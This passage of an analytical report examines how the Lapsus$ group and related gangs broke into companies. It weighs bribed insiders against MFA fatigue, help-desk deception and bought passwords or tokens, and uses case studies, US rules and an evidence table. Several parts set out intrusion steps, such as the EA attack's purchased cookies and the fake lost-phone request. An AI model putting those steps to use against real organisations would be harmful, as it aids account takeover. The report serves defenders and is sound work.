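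Employees can easily quit, because those suspected of fraud may face nothing worse than dismissal. The Board acknowledged that employment laws in some states may prevent a former employer from disclosing why someone left. It urged carriers to improve background checks and keep better track of staff as far as those laws allow, and to refer fraudulent swaps to the police.

### What US rules require

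The FCC (2023), the US telecommunications regulator, adopted rules that appeared to address much of this. The rules required wireless carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number, and to notify customers immediately of any such request. A draft of the FCC order also required carriers to keep records of SIM-change requests and how they verified the customer's identity. The rules let carriers choose how to authenticate customers, as the law firm HWG explained in *New Rules for SIM Change and Number Port Out Requests* (2023), so they do not require a hardware key for each swap.

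According to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024), carriers did not have to comply with any of the new rules until the White House budget office gave its approval, which the FCC expected in late November 2024 at the earliest. The FCC refused a request to delay compliance until March 2025, saying this was not in the public interest. But under the federal code as of 4 June 2026, in eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information*, carriers still did not have to comply with the SIM-change section until the FCC set a date, and some of the section's paragraphs were still blank.

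Older rules do require carriers to take reasonable measures against unauthorized access to customer data, and shop staff to see photo ID before disclosing that data to a customer. Carriers must also notify the Secret Service and the FBI within seven business days of establishing that someone intentionally accessed customer data without authorization or by "exceeding authorization". That wording seems to cover an employee who opens a customer's record for a bribe.

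The SIM-change section would help against bribery mainly by requiring that staff who take customers' calls or messages be unable to open a customer's data until the customer is authenticated. A corrupt employee cannot easily get past this if the carrier's system enforces it, for example by requiring a PIN that only the customer knows, but it offers little protection if the employee just has to tick a box. The section also requires training in spotting fraudulent requests, which does not help against an employee who is taking part in the fraud.

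These rules don't require carriers to publish a count of fraudulent swaps, although the Board had asked regulators to require regular reporting. Carriers file an annual certificate with the FCC that summarizes customers' complaints about the unauthorized release of their data, but they don't have to list SIM swaps separately in it or disclose whether an employee took a bribe. The Board thought fraudulent swaps were relatively infrequent, though very damaging to the victims.

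Prosecutions are a poor substitute for such a count, because many corrupt employees may be fired but never charged. Carter's case shows that a shop worker's access can still lead to large losses, but not how often workers sell that access. Two months after Carter was sentenced, a British man received six years in a US prison for a conspiracy that stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency, about 20 times the losses in Carter's case. The US Department of Justice's *British National Sentenced to 6 Years in Federal Prison for Hacking* (2026) attributed the conspiracy's break-ins at a dozen or more companies to phishing by text message, which does not require bribing anyone.

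## MFA fatigue, help-desk deception and bought passwords as cheaper routes

Lapsus$ could break into a company without finding and paying an employee willing to commit a crime. It could buy an employee's password from another criminal, send the employee login prompts until they approved one, or persuade the help desk to reset the login. These methods can also be very cheap. The hackers who broke into the game company Electronic Arts (EA) in 2021 said they had started with a $10 purchase.

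### How the methods combine

MFA fatigue normally works only if the attacker already has the user's password, because the login system sends a prompt after someone enters the right one. Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, pointed out in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that a user who keeps getting prompts can assume someone else has their password.

According to Microsoft, Lapsus$ bought passwords, collected them with infostealers, and searched public code repositories for passwords that programmers had left there. Other attackers guess passwords by trying a few common ones on many accounts. Cisco Talos (2025), Cisco's threat research arm, found that this was the most frequent attack on applications protected by MFA, followed by repeated prompts.

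A stolen session token gets around both the password and the MFA prompt, and may keep working after the user changes their password. But it eventually expires, so the attacker has to use it quickly to get more lasting access.

Help-desk staff can often reset a password and enrol a new phone for MFA, so a convincing caller might obtain both a working password and an approved MFA device. Microsoft reported that Lapsus$ used a caller who sounded like a native English speaker, and that the group could answer security questions such as the first street an employee had lived on. The Cyber Safety Review Board also heard of a few cases in which attackers posed as help-desk staff in chat messages and encouraged employees to approve MFA prompts.

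Microsoft came closest to ranking these methods when it described how Lapsus$ got past MFA. It said the two main techniques were reusing stolen session tokens and sending MFA prompts to people whose passwords the group had stolen. It also listed paying employees for MFA approval among the group's methods, but not as one of the main two.

### Electronic Arts, June 2021

EA announced on 10 June that criminals had stolen a "limited amount of game source code and related tools" (Vanian, 2021, *EA just suffered a major hack*). The hackers said they had 780 gigabytes of data, including the code for FIFA 21 and Frostbite, the engine behind several other EA games.

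A representative of the hackers described the break-in to Motherboard:

1. They bought stolen cookies for $10 and used them to enter EA's Slack as an employee who was already logged in.
2. They messaged IT support and said they had lost their phone at a party the night before.
3. They asked for an MFA token to get into the corporate network, and IT support gave them one. The representative said this worked twice.
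4. Inside the network, they found a service that EA's developers used for compiling games. They created a virtual machine there to see more of the network, then downloaded source code from another service.

The first two steps depended on each other. The cookies only got the hackers into a chat system, but there they could write from a colleague's real account, which probably made the story about the phone more believable than a call from a stranger would have been.

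The hackers gave Motherboard screenshots, including the Slack conversation, and EA then confirmed the outline of their account. EA did not explain in its public statement how the hackers got in, so they are the only source for the $10 price.

Allison Nixon, the researcher who had been tracking Lapsus$'s members, linked the group to the EA theft, but said only that at least one member appeared to have taken part. In May 2021 someone used the Telegram account of WhiteDoxbin, later the group's apparent leader, to sign up for an attack-for-hire service as "@breachbase". Krebs on Security reported that a user called Breachbase then posted the first news of the theft on a criminal forum. The matching name is good evidence that WhiteDoxbin was involved, though he could have been advertising the stolen code rather than breaking in. The theft also came months before Lapsus$ became widely known, so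 it is safer to treat it as a member's earlier work than as an attack by the group.

### Cisco, May 2022

Cisco discovered a possible break-in on 24 May 2022, and Cisco Talos (2022) published a detailed account that August. An employee had saved their Cisco password in Chrome, which copied it to their personal Google account. The attacker took over the Google account, though Talos does not explain how, and so got the password without attacking Cisco's own systems.

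The attacker still needed the employee to approve a login, and tried both MFA fatigue and phone calls. The employee reported several calls over several days. The callers spoke English in various accents and claimed to work for support organizations the employee trusted. Eventually the employee approved a prompt, which let the attacker into Cisco's VPN.

The attacker then enrolled several new devices for MFA and no longer needed the employee's help. After gaining administrator rights, the attacker logged in to many systems, which alerted Cisco's security team. The attacker copied login data from the servers that manage employees' accounts, and files from one employee's folder on Box, a file-sharing service. Cisco said the files were not sensitive and that it had found no evidence that the attacker had accessed its product development or code-signing systems.

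Cisco reset every employee's password and removed the attacker, who tried for the next few weeks to get back in but failed. The attacker mostly targeted people who seemed likely to have changed only one character of their old password. The attacker also emailed Cisco executives, once with a screenshot of the stolen Box files, but made no specific threats or demands.

Talos had moderate to high confidence that the attacker was an initial access broker with ties to Lapsus$, to the Yanluowang ransomware gang and to UNC2447, a criminal group with links to Russia. It based the Lapsus$ connection on some matching methods, which is fairly weak evidence because many criminals used the same ones. Talos also thought the activity looked like preparation for ransomware, which Lapsus$ did not use, though the Board mentions reports that Yanluowang had some connection with Lapsus$ members. Uber later named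 Cisco as a company that Lapsus$ had breached, a stronger claim than Cisco's own researchers made.

### Uber, September 2022

Uber's *Security update* (2022) describes a simpler attack. Malware on a contractor's personal device had exposed their Uber password, which the attacker probably bought on the dark web. The attacker repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor eventually accepted one. Uber does not say whether the attacker also phoned or messaged the contractor.

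From that account, the attacker got into several other employees' accounts, and through those gained greater permissions in tools such as Slack and Google's office software. The attacker posted a message to the whole company on Slack and changed a network setting so that some internal sites displayed a graphic image. Uber found that the attacker had downloaded some Slack messages and information from a tool its finance team used for invoices. The attacker could also see reports of security flaws in Uber's products, but Uber said it had fixed them all. It found no sign that the attacker had reached users' accounts or the systems that run its apps.

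Uber published this explanation within days, while it was still investigating, and said only that the purchase was "likely". Prosecutors later put the damage to Uber at nearly $3 million, according to Insurance Journal.

Of the three attacks, the Uber breach is the most firmly tied to a Lapsus$ member. Uber said it believed the attacker was affiliated with the group, and a London jury found in 2023 that Arion Kurtaj had carried out the attack. This was not a conviction. Psychiatrists had assessed him as unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, as William explained in *Teen hacked Uber and Revolut during cyber crime spree, jury finds*. According to Hindustan Times, he pleaded guilty in November 2026 to hacking Uber.

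At both Uber and Cisco, the password leaked from somewhere the employer did not control. In March 2022, Microsoft had advised companies to remind employees not to store work passwords in browsers or in password vaults secured with personal logins. Reports of both attacks also make bribery unlikely, because an employee who had sold their approval would have had no reason to ignore the first prompts or to make the attackers phone for several days.

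### How often people approve a prompt they did not start

Few people approve these prompts, but enough do for the method to work. Weinert wrote in September 2022 that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up but so is MFA adoption* (2024) cited Microsoft's count of roughly 6,000 MFA fatigue attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023.

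Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* analyzed 15,000 attacks on users of Duo, an MFA product that Cisco sells, between June 2023 and May 2024, and found that users had accepted 5 percent. Most of the users who accepted had received between one and five prompts, and only a very small number had received 20 to 50. This is compatible with Microsoft's figure, because if each prompt had a 1 percent chance of success, five prompts would together have a chance of almost 5 percent.

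The FBI told the Board that attackers sometimes sent prompts late at night, possibly because a tired person is more likely to give in. Talos found that attackers sent most prompts during or just before US working hours. The prompts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. on the East Coast, when many people are logging in and an extra prompt may not look suspicious. Most successful attacks involved few requests, which suggests that confusion works more often than exhaustion, despite the name "MFA fatigue".

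In a quarter of the incidents Talos handled in the first quarter of 2024, the underlying cause was that users accepted fraudulent prompts. This is consistent with the 5 percent figure, because companies rarely call in outside investigators for an attack that failed. Some of those users may have accepted the prompts deliberately, since Talos's investigators had also seen insiders do so.

Number matching makes a mistaken approval much harder, because someone who did not start the login cannot see the number they have to type. Microsoft tested it in customers' live systems, alongside a display of the login's location and application. Weinert reported that the two measures "eliminated" MFA fatigue attacks. He did not say how many users the tests covered, and he was recommending his own company's product, but the result is plausible against attackers who only send prompts. Microsoft later made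 number matching compulsory for push notifications in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

An attacker who is also talking to the user can get around number matching by telling them the number. Weinert acknowledged this and wrote that users should not accept a number sent to them separately. Some people probably would accept one, since Cisco's employee eventually believed one of the callers, or at least gave in. Attackers can also rent phishing kits such as Tycoon 2FA, which puts a fake page between the user and the real website, passes on the MFA request and copies the session token once the user has logged in.

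### How attackers got in during 2025

More recent figures suggest that attackers have put more effort into phone calls. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In cases where Mandiant could identify how the attackers first got in, they exploited software flaws 32 percent of the time and used voice phishing, meaning deception by phone, 11 percent of the time. In another 10 percent, they used a foothold that a different group had already gained. Stolen credentials fell to 9 percent, from 16 percent in 2024, and email phishing fell to 6 percent.

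Insiders also accounted for 6 percent, but Mandiant found that most of them were North Korean IT workers, who typically get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. It did find evidence of criminals bribing employees and contractors for their logins. Since most of the insiders were North Korean workers, bribed staff could have provided the initial access in no more than about 3 percent of cases.

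That ceiling applies only to insiders Mandiant identified. Mandiant typically classifies a case as stolen credentials when the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid account, so a case in which an employee secretly sold the login could easily be counted there. Insiders were also more common in Mandiant's cloud investigations, where they accounted for 14 percent, according to SecurityWeek. Voice phishing accounted for 23 percent and stolen credentials for 16 percent. SecurityWeek did not report how many of the insiders had taken bribes.

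Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* gives a very different figure for phishing: it provided initial access in 40 percent of incidents in 2025. The two companies have different clients and probably different categories, so neither set of percentages describes break-ins in general. But Talos also saw phone deception increase. Attacks in which an intruder got their own device accepted for MFA rose by 178 percent, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering the devices. Number matching does not stop an intruder whose device is registered, because they can see the number and type it into their own phone.

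Cisco fell for another phone call in July 2025, three years after the first break-in. The caller deceived a company representative and exported basic profile information about Cisco.com account holders from a customer database (Cisco, 2025). By then, Cisco's own researchers had published detailed advice about such calls.

### Paying people to make the calls

In February 2026 Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a gang thought to include people from Lapsus$, offered to pay women to call companies' IT help desks. Miller-Osborn (2026), in *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women*, reported that the threat-monitoring company Dataminr had seen the offer on a public Telegram channel on 22 February. The gang promised them $500 to $1,000 a call and a script.

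Miller-Osborn described the money as an upfront payment. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are hiring women for more authentic social engineering scams*, which also drew on the posts Dataminr collected, reported that the amount depended on "success and hit rate" and that applicants had to answer screening questions. The gang may have meant a fixed payment with a higher rate for callers who did well. Neither account identifies a woman who took the job, so they are evidence only of an offer, as is most of what is known about the original Lapsus$ advertisements.

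Dataminr thought the gang wanted female callers because help-desk staff might be trained to expect a different kind of attacker. Another, simpler reason may be that a man who phones as a female employee is likely to raise suspicion, so a gang with only male callers can impersonate only some of a company's staff.

The fee is the same as the lowest bribes the Board had heard of for a SIM swap, but a hired caller, unlike a bribed phone-company employee, has no access to sell. The gang pays her to deceive someone who has it. She can live anywhere and needs only a convincing voice, so the gang has far more people to choose from than it would among one company's employees. The target company cannot vet her or monitor her computer. Its best defense is to have the help desk check who is calling. Dataminr recommended a video call or a second internal check before staff reset a password or change MFA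 settings.

The gang may not have given up on bribery, since it had advertised for insiders only four months earlier. But paying people to make calls gave it an alternative at companies where nobody replied to the advertisement.

### How the costs compare

The prices below come from a handful of cases and offers, so they are a rough guide at best.

| Route | Price | Speed | Risk of exposure | Repeatability | Main defence |
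|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought session token | $10, according to the EA hackers | Immediate, until the token expires | Low at first | High, if more tokens are for sale | Short login sessions; access only from company-managed computers |
| Bought password and MFA fatigue | The price of the password | Minutes to days | The employee may report the prompts | High, with each new password | Number matching or FIDO2 keys |
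| Help-desk deception | Nothing, or $500 to $1,000 for a hired caller | One call, if it works | Support staff may become suspicious | High, until the help desk changes its checks | Identity checks that personal details alone cannot satisfy |
| Paid insider | $500 to $1,000 for some SIM swaps; offers of up to $20,000 a week | Depends on finding someone willing | The employee may report the offer | High while the employee keeps their job and stays willing | Narrow permissions; control over work computers |

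Stolen logins are cheap enough for an attacker to try many. At the 5 percent acceptance rate Talos measured, an attacker with passwords for 14 employees of one company would have about an even chance of getting at least one to approve a prompt, assuming each employee decides independently. If each password cost $10, the set would cost $140, less than a third of the lowest bribe the Board mentioned. A login at a well-known company might cost much more, but a failed attempt would still be a small loss.

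Buying access can also be fast. Kutscher (2026) reported in *M-Trends 2026* that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Such groups often work as partners, and the first may install the second's malware during the original attack. A buyer without such a partnership would take longer to get a password from a market, but would not have to negotiate with an employee.

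A failed bribe is probably riskier for the attacker than a failed login. An employee who receives strange login prompts learns that their password has leaked and can change it, but one who is offered a bribe learns that a criminal wants access to their employer, and has a way to contact that criminal that the police may be able to use. Egor Kriuchkov was arrested for this reason after he offered a bribe to a Tesla employee.

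Paying an insider makes more sense when the cheaper methods don't work. Infostealers collect logins from whoever they infect, so an attacker may find none for sale from the company they want to break into. That company may also have number matching, FIDO2 keys and a help desk that checks callers properly. A FIDO2 key protects against a deceptive caller only if the help desk won't replace it with something weaker over the phone. A company that gets all of this right leaves an outsider with few people to trick.

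An insider can also help an attacker go unnoticed for longer. At T-Mobile, the real owners of the stolen logins kept locking Lapsus$ out by accident. Employees who had sold their access could have avoided this. For an attacker who needs weeks inside a particular company, that may be worth far more than the extra money an insider costs.

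## How often a paid insider opened the way

Lapsus$ had cheaper methods than bribery, but it could still have bribed employees often. Prosecutors, researchers or the attackers themselves have linked at least 16 well-known break-ins to Lapsus$ or its members. In the coverage of the 2023 London trial, the Cyber Safety Review Board's report, Microsoft's analysis and Krebs's reporting, no named victim confirms a paid insider. For 11 of the 16 break-ins, these sources do not fully explain how the attackers got in, so a paid insider remains possible.

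### What the London trial revealed

Arion Kurtaj and a 17-year-old co-defendant stood trial in the summer of 2023 over attacks on the phone company BT/EE and on Nvidia. Only Kurtaj faced charges over the attacks on Revolut, Uber and Rockstar.

The Rockstar break-in had the most detailed evidence of method. According to Insurance Journal, prosecutors said the hackers got in on 16 September 2022 by posing as an employee or contractor who had lost or forgotten a password. When a former employee's login failed, they used an account linked to a contractor. They then used the former employee's credentials to reach a system connected with game development. Rockstar's logs showed that the attackers had enrolled a phone of the same type and specification as the iPhone that police later seized from Kurtaj's hotel room.

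This looks like help-desk deception, although the coverage does not say whom the hackers deceived. That makes a paid insider unlikely, because an attacker who had paid a contractor would not need to impersonate one. The source of the former employee's credentials is less clear. That person could have sold them, since the group's March 2022 notice had invited offers from people who had left a company but still had access. The hackers could also have bought them on a criminal market that sells old passwords.

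The evidence on Nvidia was weaker. In Gulf News' *Two teens accused of masterminding hacks on Grand Theft Auto and Uber*, prosecutors said the two teenagers had seized control of two contractors' accounts. "Seized" suggests that the contractors did not cooperate, but the hackers may have bought the passwords, tricked the contractors or done something else.

Prosecutors said the teenagers hacked BT/EE's servers between July and November 2021 and threatened to release source code. The hackers also carried out SIM swaps against the company's customers. One customer lost more than £54,000 from an account at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Cumiskey (2023), in *Hackers ’emptied’ victims’ accounts and tried to blackmail GTA maker, court told*, mentioned another who lost £38,000. The purpose of these swaps was to rob customers, so they should not be counted as the way into BT/EE. Someone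 had to transfer the customers' phone numbers to other SIM cards, but the coverage does not say whether the hackers used stolen staff accounts, deceived employees or paid them.

The only evidence about Revolut is a remark in Insurance Journal that Kurtaj had used "similar tactics" there and at Uber days before the Rockstar attack. The phrase can't mean much more than deception in general, because the Uber attack relied on MFA fatigue, which is quite different from pretending to have lost a password.

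None of this coverage mentions a bribed employee. The prosecution would have had reason to bring one up, because the defense portrayed the attacks as the work of silly teenagers out for a laugh, and evidence of bribery would have made that harder to believe.

Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants carried out the attacks, but they did not have to explain where every password came from. William reported that neither defendant gave evidence. Kurtaj refused to give police the PIN to his phone, and police could not get into the cryptocurrency accounts associated with the two teenagers. Payments to insiders would most likely have appeared in those accounts.

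The jury decided only whether Kurtaj had committed the acts and made no separate finding on how he got in. Even the description of how he broke into Rockstar is therefore the prosecution's account, not a court finding.

### What victims and leaked messages revealed

Okta, which manages logins for other companies, lost control of some of its internal tools in January 2022. The Cyber Safety Review Board, citing Okta's account, wrote that the attacker had compromised the computer of a support contractor at one of Okta's outsourcers. The outsourcer was Sitel. Nothing in the Board's account suggests that the contractor was paid, but its wording would fit malware, a contractor who fell for a trick, or a contractor who installed remote-support software for money.

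Microsoft also said little about its own breach. It said that the attackers had compromised one account and that their tactics "reflect the tactics and techniques discussed in this blog". The blog post discusses stolen passwords, MFA fatigue and paid employees, among other methods, so it gives little indication of which ones the attackers used against Microsoft.

Globant, a software consultancy, acknowledged a break-in on 30 March 2022, after Lapsus$ had published 70 gigabytes of its data. KrebsOnSecurity found in the group's private messages that the members had used a stolen access token that was five years old, and were amazed that it still worked. Anyone with a working token can get in without bribing an insider. The token was older than the group, although someone could have stolen it long after it was issued.

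Samsung confirmed on 7 March 2022 that the group had stolen its data. The Board's report does not explain how, and its evidence on LG and Vodafone is mostly the group's own claims. Lapsus$ said it had posted hashed (scrambled) passwords for LG's employee and service accounts. It also said it had 200 gigabytes of Vodafone's source code, a claim Vodafone was investigating in March 2022.

Evidence of how Lapsus$ got in is poorest for Latin America and Portugal, where most of its early victims were. The Board notes that attackers defaced a media company's website with a ransom note, and it cites a news story about Impresa's Portuguese television channel SIC. It does not say how the attackers got in, and how the group got into Claro is equally unclear.

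The one clue about Brazil's Health Ministry comes from *Brazil investigates use of staff credentials in cyberattacks against government bodies* (2021), which reported that the presidency's security office had found attackers using civil servants' credentials to get into government systems. The office first published its warnings on 8 December, two days before news broke of the attack on the ministry, and revised them about a week later. The finding may therefore concern other agencies. Even if it covers the ministry, the attackers could have used credentials that no civil servant had sold.

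Brazil's federal audit court, the Tribunal de Contas da União, also examined the break-in at the ministry as part of a survey of security across the federal government. Its *Acórdão 1768/2022 Plenário* (2022) found weaknesses in how public bodies had adopted security controls. Weak controls make theft easier, so attackers would have had less need to pay an insider, but this is only indirect evidence about one break-in.

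### The 16 break-ins

The table grades the evidence for how the hackers got in each time. "Confirmed" means the victim or a court stated the method, "investigators" means prosecutors or other investigators stated it, and "attackers" means it comes from the hackers' own claims or messages. "Unknown" means the method does not appear in the trial coverage or in the accounts from the Board, Microsoft and Krebs, although the company may have disclosed it elsewhere. The last column shows whether a paid insider could have been involved, based on that evidence.

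| Victim | Documented way in | Source | Grade | Paid insider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA, June 2021 | Bought cookies, then deceived IT support | Krebs on Security | Attackers | Unlikely |
| BT/EE, July to November 2021 | None | None | Unknown | Possible |
| Brazil's Health Ministry, December 2021 | Perhaps civil servants' logins | *Brazil investigates use of staff credentials in cyberattacks against government bodies* | Unknown | Possible |
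| Claro, December 2021 | None | None | Unknown | Possible |
| Impresa, January 2022 | None | None | Unknown | Possible |
| Okta through Sitel, January 2022 | A contractor's computer; how is not stated | Cyber Safety Review Board | Confirmed in part | Possible |
| Nvidia, February 2022 | Two contractors' accounts; how is not stated | Gulf News | Investigators, in part | Possible |
| Samsung, March 2022 | None | None | Unknown | Possible |
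| Vodafone, March 2022 | None | None | Unknown | Possible |
| T-Mobile, March 2022 | Bought or found VPN logins | KrebsOnSecurity | Attackers; T-Mobile confirmed stolen credentials | Unlikely |
| Microsoft, March 2022 | One account; how is not stated | Microsoft | Confirmed in part | Possible |
| LG, March 2022 | None | None | Unknown | Possible |
| Globant, March 2022 | Stolen access token | KrebsOnSecurity | Attackers | Unlikely |
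| Uber, September 2022 | Probably a bought password, then MFA fatigue | Uber's own statement | Confirmed | Unlikely |
| Revolut, September 2022 | Unspecified deception | Insurance Journal | Investigators, in part | Possible |
| Rockstar, September 2022 | Posed as a worker with a lost password | Insurance Journal | Investigators | Unlikely |

### What share the evidence allows

Suppose a particular method is documented in *k* of *n* break-ins, and the evidence on another *u* is too incomplete to rule it out. The share of break-ins that used the method is then at least *k/n*, if none of the uncertain cases used it, and at most *(k + u)/n*, if all of them did.

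For paid insiders, *n* is 16, *k* is 0 and *u* is 11. The share could be anything from 0 to 11/16, or 69 percent. The same calculation for the other methods gives these ranges:

| Method | Documented (*k*) | Uncertain (*u*) | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid insider | 0 | 11 | 0% | 69% |
| SIM swap | 0 | 12 | 0% | 75% |
| MFA fatigue | 1 | 12 | 6% | 81% |
| Help-desk deception | 2 | 12 | 13% | 88% |
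| Stolen or bought password or token | 4 | 12 | 25% | 100% |

One break-in can involve several methods, so the rows overlap. EA counts toward stolen logins and help-desk deception, and Uber counts toward stolen logins and MFA fatigue. T-Mobile is uncertain for SIM swaps, MFA fatigue and help-desk deception because the leaked messages show where the group got its passwords but not how it passed any MFA check there. Rockstar is uncertain for stolen logins because of the former employee's credentials.

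The ranges are too wide to rank the methods, mostly because some companies never explained what happened or said only that an account was "compromised". Stolen logins appear most often in the documented cases, but those may just be the cases that victims and hackers are most willing to talk about.

A less cautious reading narrows the range for insiders a little. If "seized" at Nvidia, "compromising" at Okta's outsourcer and "similar tactics" at Revolut all mean that no employee cooperated, the number of uncertain cases falls to eight and the highest possible share for insiders falls to 50 percent. The people who chose those words probably meant this, but they may not have known whether anyone had taken a bribe.

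The list may also include break-ins that don't belong on it. Fortune (2022) reported that researchers working for the attacked companies believed a teenager near Oxford was the mastermind, but could not conclusively tie him to every hack Lapsus$ had claimed. The EA break-in may have been a member's own project, and the evidence on LG and Vodafone is mostly the group's own claims. Without these three, nine of the remaining 13 cases are uncertain, which is still 69 percent.

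Adding victims missing from the table changes the result more. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the security firm Flashpoint counted 15 victims in Latin America and Portugal after the Health Ministry. At most three of them are in the table. Adding 12 more break-ins where the method of entry is unknown raises the upper limit for paid insiders to 23 out of 28, or 82 percent.

The result also depends on counting companies rather than separate intrusions. T-Mobile has one row, although Lapsus$ got in several times with different employees' logins. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) found that SIM-swapping groups claimed access to T-Mobile's employee tools on 104 days in the second half of 2022. A count of intrusions could easily reflect T-Mobile more than all the other companies combined.

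Even with the uncertain cases set aside, the five in which a paid insider seems unlikely are weak evidence that paid insiders were rare. If insiders had opened the way in a fifth of all break-ins, five break-ins chosen at random would include no insider about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the true share were 45 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of finding none (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

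These five are also not a random sample. The method at EA is public because the hackers gave an interview, and the methods at T-Mobile and Globant are public because an enemy of the group's leader leaked its messages. Hackers have less reason to reveal that they bribed an employee than that they bought a $10 cookie, because revealing the bribe might get the employee arrested.

### What Microsoft and the Board add

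Microsoft provides the best evidence that paid insiders enabled at least one break-in. It said it had found "instances" of access through recruited employees, and it had investigated some of the intrusions itself, so it was not just repeating the group's advertisement for insiders. It may have left out the victims' names because they were customers.

Microsoft's use of the plural implies at least two cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board wrote that Lapsus$ attacked "dozens" of organizations, which should mean at least 24. Two cases would be 8 percent of 24 organizations, or 3 percent of 60. These percentages are minimums, since Microsoft may have seen more than two cases and other investigators may have seen others. Microsoft's cases could be among the 11 uncertain ones in the table or involve companies that have never come forward.

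The 16 public accounts could have missed bribes, since they missed SIM swaps. The table contains no break-in that began with a SIM swap, but Microsoft saw the group perform one before signing in to a corporate network, and the Board heard of several such cases among the groups it studied.

The Board's own wording might seem to offer a rough ranking, but it uses different units for different methods:

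- Buying stolen logins was a highly effective way in for "many of the attacks".
- Attackers got in through SIM swaps "in several instances".
- "Some of the threat actors" paid employees and contractors.

The first two phrases refer to attacks and the third to attackers. "Some of the threat actors" could describe two groups that bribed ten employees each or two that bribed one each. All three phrases also cover the related gangs that the Board studied along with Lapsus$.

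The group exploited Active Directory in an estimated 40 to 60 percent of its compromises, but it did so to gain greater privileges once inside. The estimate therefore also doesn't show how often a paid employee provided the initial access.

Other passages in the Board's report that seem to be about bribery cover more than that. The report says that the "exploitation of insiders" in supply chains made the attacks harder to deal with, but that phrase can include insiders who were tricked. It also says that managing insider risk strongly affected how well organizations defended themselves, because an outsider using an employee's account looks much like a disloyal employee and the same monitoring can catch both.

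Press reports further blurred the distinction between bribing employees and tricking them. Krebs on Security summarized Microsoft as saying that Lapsus$ mostly got in through "social engineering", and explained that this meant bribing or tricking employees. Microsoft's examples of social engineering were repeated MFA prompts and calls to the help desk. SC Media applied the same label to the Uber attack, which probably began with a bought password. Readers who think the term includes bribery could conclude that most Lapsus$ break-ins involved a bribe, which Microsoft did not claim.

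### Why bribery may be more or less common than it looks

The Board heard that some organizations hesitated to share information about attacks because they feared lawsuits, regulators, damage to their reputation and the loss of attorney-client privilege. Outsourcers have even more to lose, because some of their clients left after the attacks and brought the work in-house, and several outsourcers have faced class-action lawsuits over data breaches. An outsourcer that suspects one of its agents took a bribe therefore has an incentive to describe the agent as a victim.

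A company may find it just as embarrassing to admit that its help desk reset a password for a teenager as to admit that an employee took a bribe. Some might prefer to blame a corrupt employee, since that makes the company look betrayed rather than careless. Fear of embarrassment helps explain why so many methods are unknown, but it is weaker evidence that the unknown method was bribery.

The true number of paid insiders is probably higher than the number investigators have identified, though nobody has published a way of estimating the difference. An employee who sold a login has every reason to say it was stolen, so investigators who cannot tell a bribe from a theft will tend to record a theft. They are less likely to make the opposite mistake, because an employee whose login was stolen has no reason to claim to have sold it.

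Microsoft and Krebs both published a screenshot of Lapsus$'s recruitment notice, but a purchase on a criminal market produces no such image. People may well remember the notice and so overestimate how often the group got in by paying insiders.

Lapsus$'s best-known notice seeking insiders appeared on 10 March 2022, too late to have recruited anyone for the Nvidia and Samsung thefts. Prosecutors dated the Nvidia attack to 15 February, and Krebs dated it to 26 February. The notice may have been a sign that the group was short of insiders.

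Seven of the break-ins in the table came to light after the notice: T-Mobile, Microsoft, LG, Globant, Uber, Revolut and Rockstar. Four of these have another documented way in, so Lapsus$ could have recruited an insider through the notice in at most three of the 16 cases (Microsoft, LG and Revolut).

This limit applies only to the notice, because Krebs's sources said that the group had been recruiting since at least November 2021. That was early enough to have found insiders for the attacks on the Health Ministry, Claro, Impresa, Okta, Nvidia and Samsung. The attack on EA and most of the one on BT/EE came before that. Members with a background in SIM swapping might already have known corrupt phone-company staff, but there is no evidence that any of them helped the group get into BT/EE's servers.

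### What the group did when it needed an insider

The private messages between Lapsus$ members from March 2022 are the evidence least affected by publicity, because the members did not expect outsiders to read them. They also date from the weeks just after the recruitment notice, when any recruits should have been getting in touch. In the messages that KrebsOnSecurity described, the members repeatedly bought access from criminal markets and then struggled to get the victim's VPN to accept their own devices.

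Lapsus$'s hardest target was Iqor, a customer-support outsourcer in Florida. A member known as Amtrak planned to buy Iqor logins as they came on sale, and wrote that the sellers restocked every three or four days. But Iqor restricted which devices employees could log in from. The group spent days asking Iqor's support staff to change the multi-factor authentication settings on accounts it had bought. The staff kept refusing unless the request came from an authorized device, and Lapsus$ eventually gave up.

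A paid insider at Iqor could have installed AnyDesk on a work computer, letting the group use a device the company already trusted. Iqor was also the kind of business whose employees the group had tried to recruit in its notice. Yet the members kept buying passwords and pleading with strangers, which suggests they had no paid insider there.

The group had the same trouble with an airline in the Middle East. It had bought access to the airline's systems but failed to enroll its members' phones, even though one member, Mox, impersonated an employee in fluent Arabic. It had more success at SASCAR, a Brazilian fleet-management company that is not in the table. White, the group's leader, had "bought and talked his way" into SASCAR's systems, according to Krebs. That could describe a bribe, but it more likely means a purchased login and a deceived employee, since the members often bought logins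 on criminal markets.

These messages cover one week, Krebs chose which of them to describe, and White may have dealt with recruits privately. Still, they show why Lapsus$ would want paid insiders, and they show the group working on several targets without any. Given these messages and Microsoft's statement, paid insiders most likely provided access in a small minority of the group's break-ins, although the public record does not rule out a share of half or more.

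## Later cases in which criminals did pay employees

Neither Microsoft nor the Cyber Safety Review Board named an employee who took money from Lapsus$, so the best evidence of what bribery costs and achieves comes from later cases. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told investors that criminals appeared to have paid some of its support agents. The security company CrowdStrike fired an insider that year, and a gang said it had offered him $25,000. Someone claiming to work for a ransomware group also tried to recruit a BBC journalist, who wrote about it.

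### What Coinbase's support agents sold

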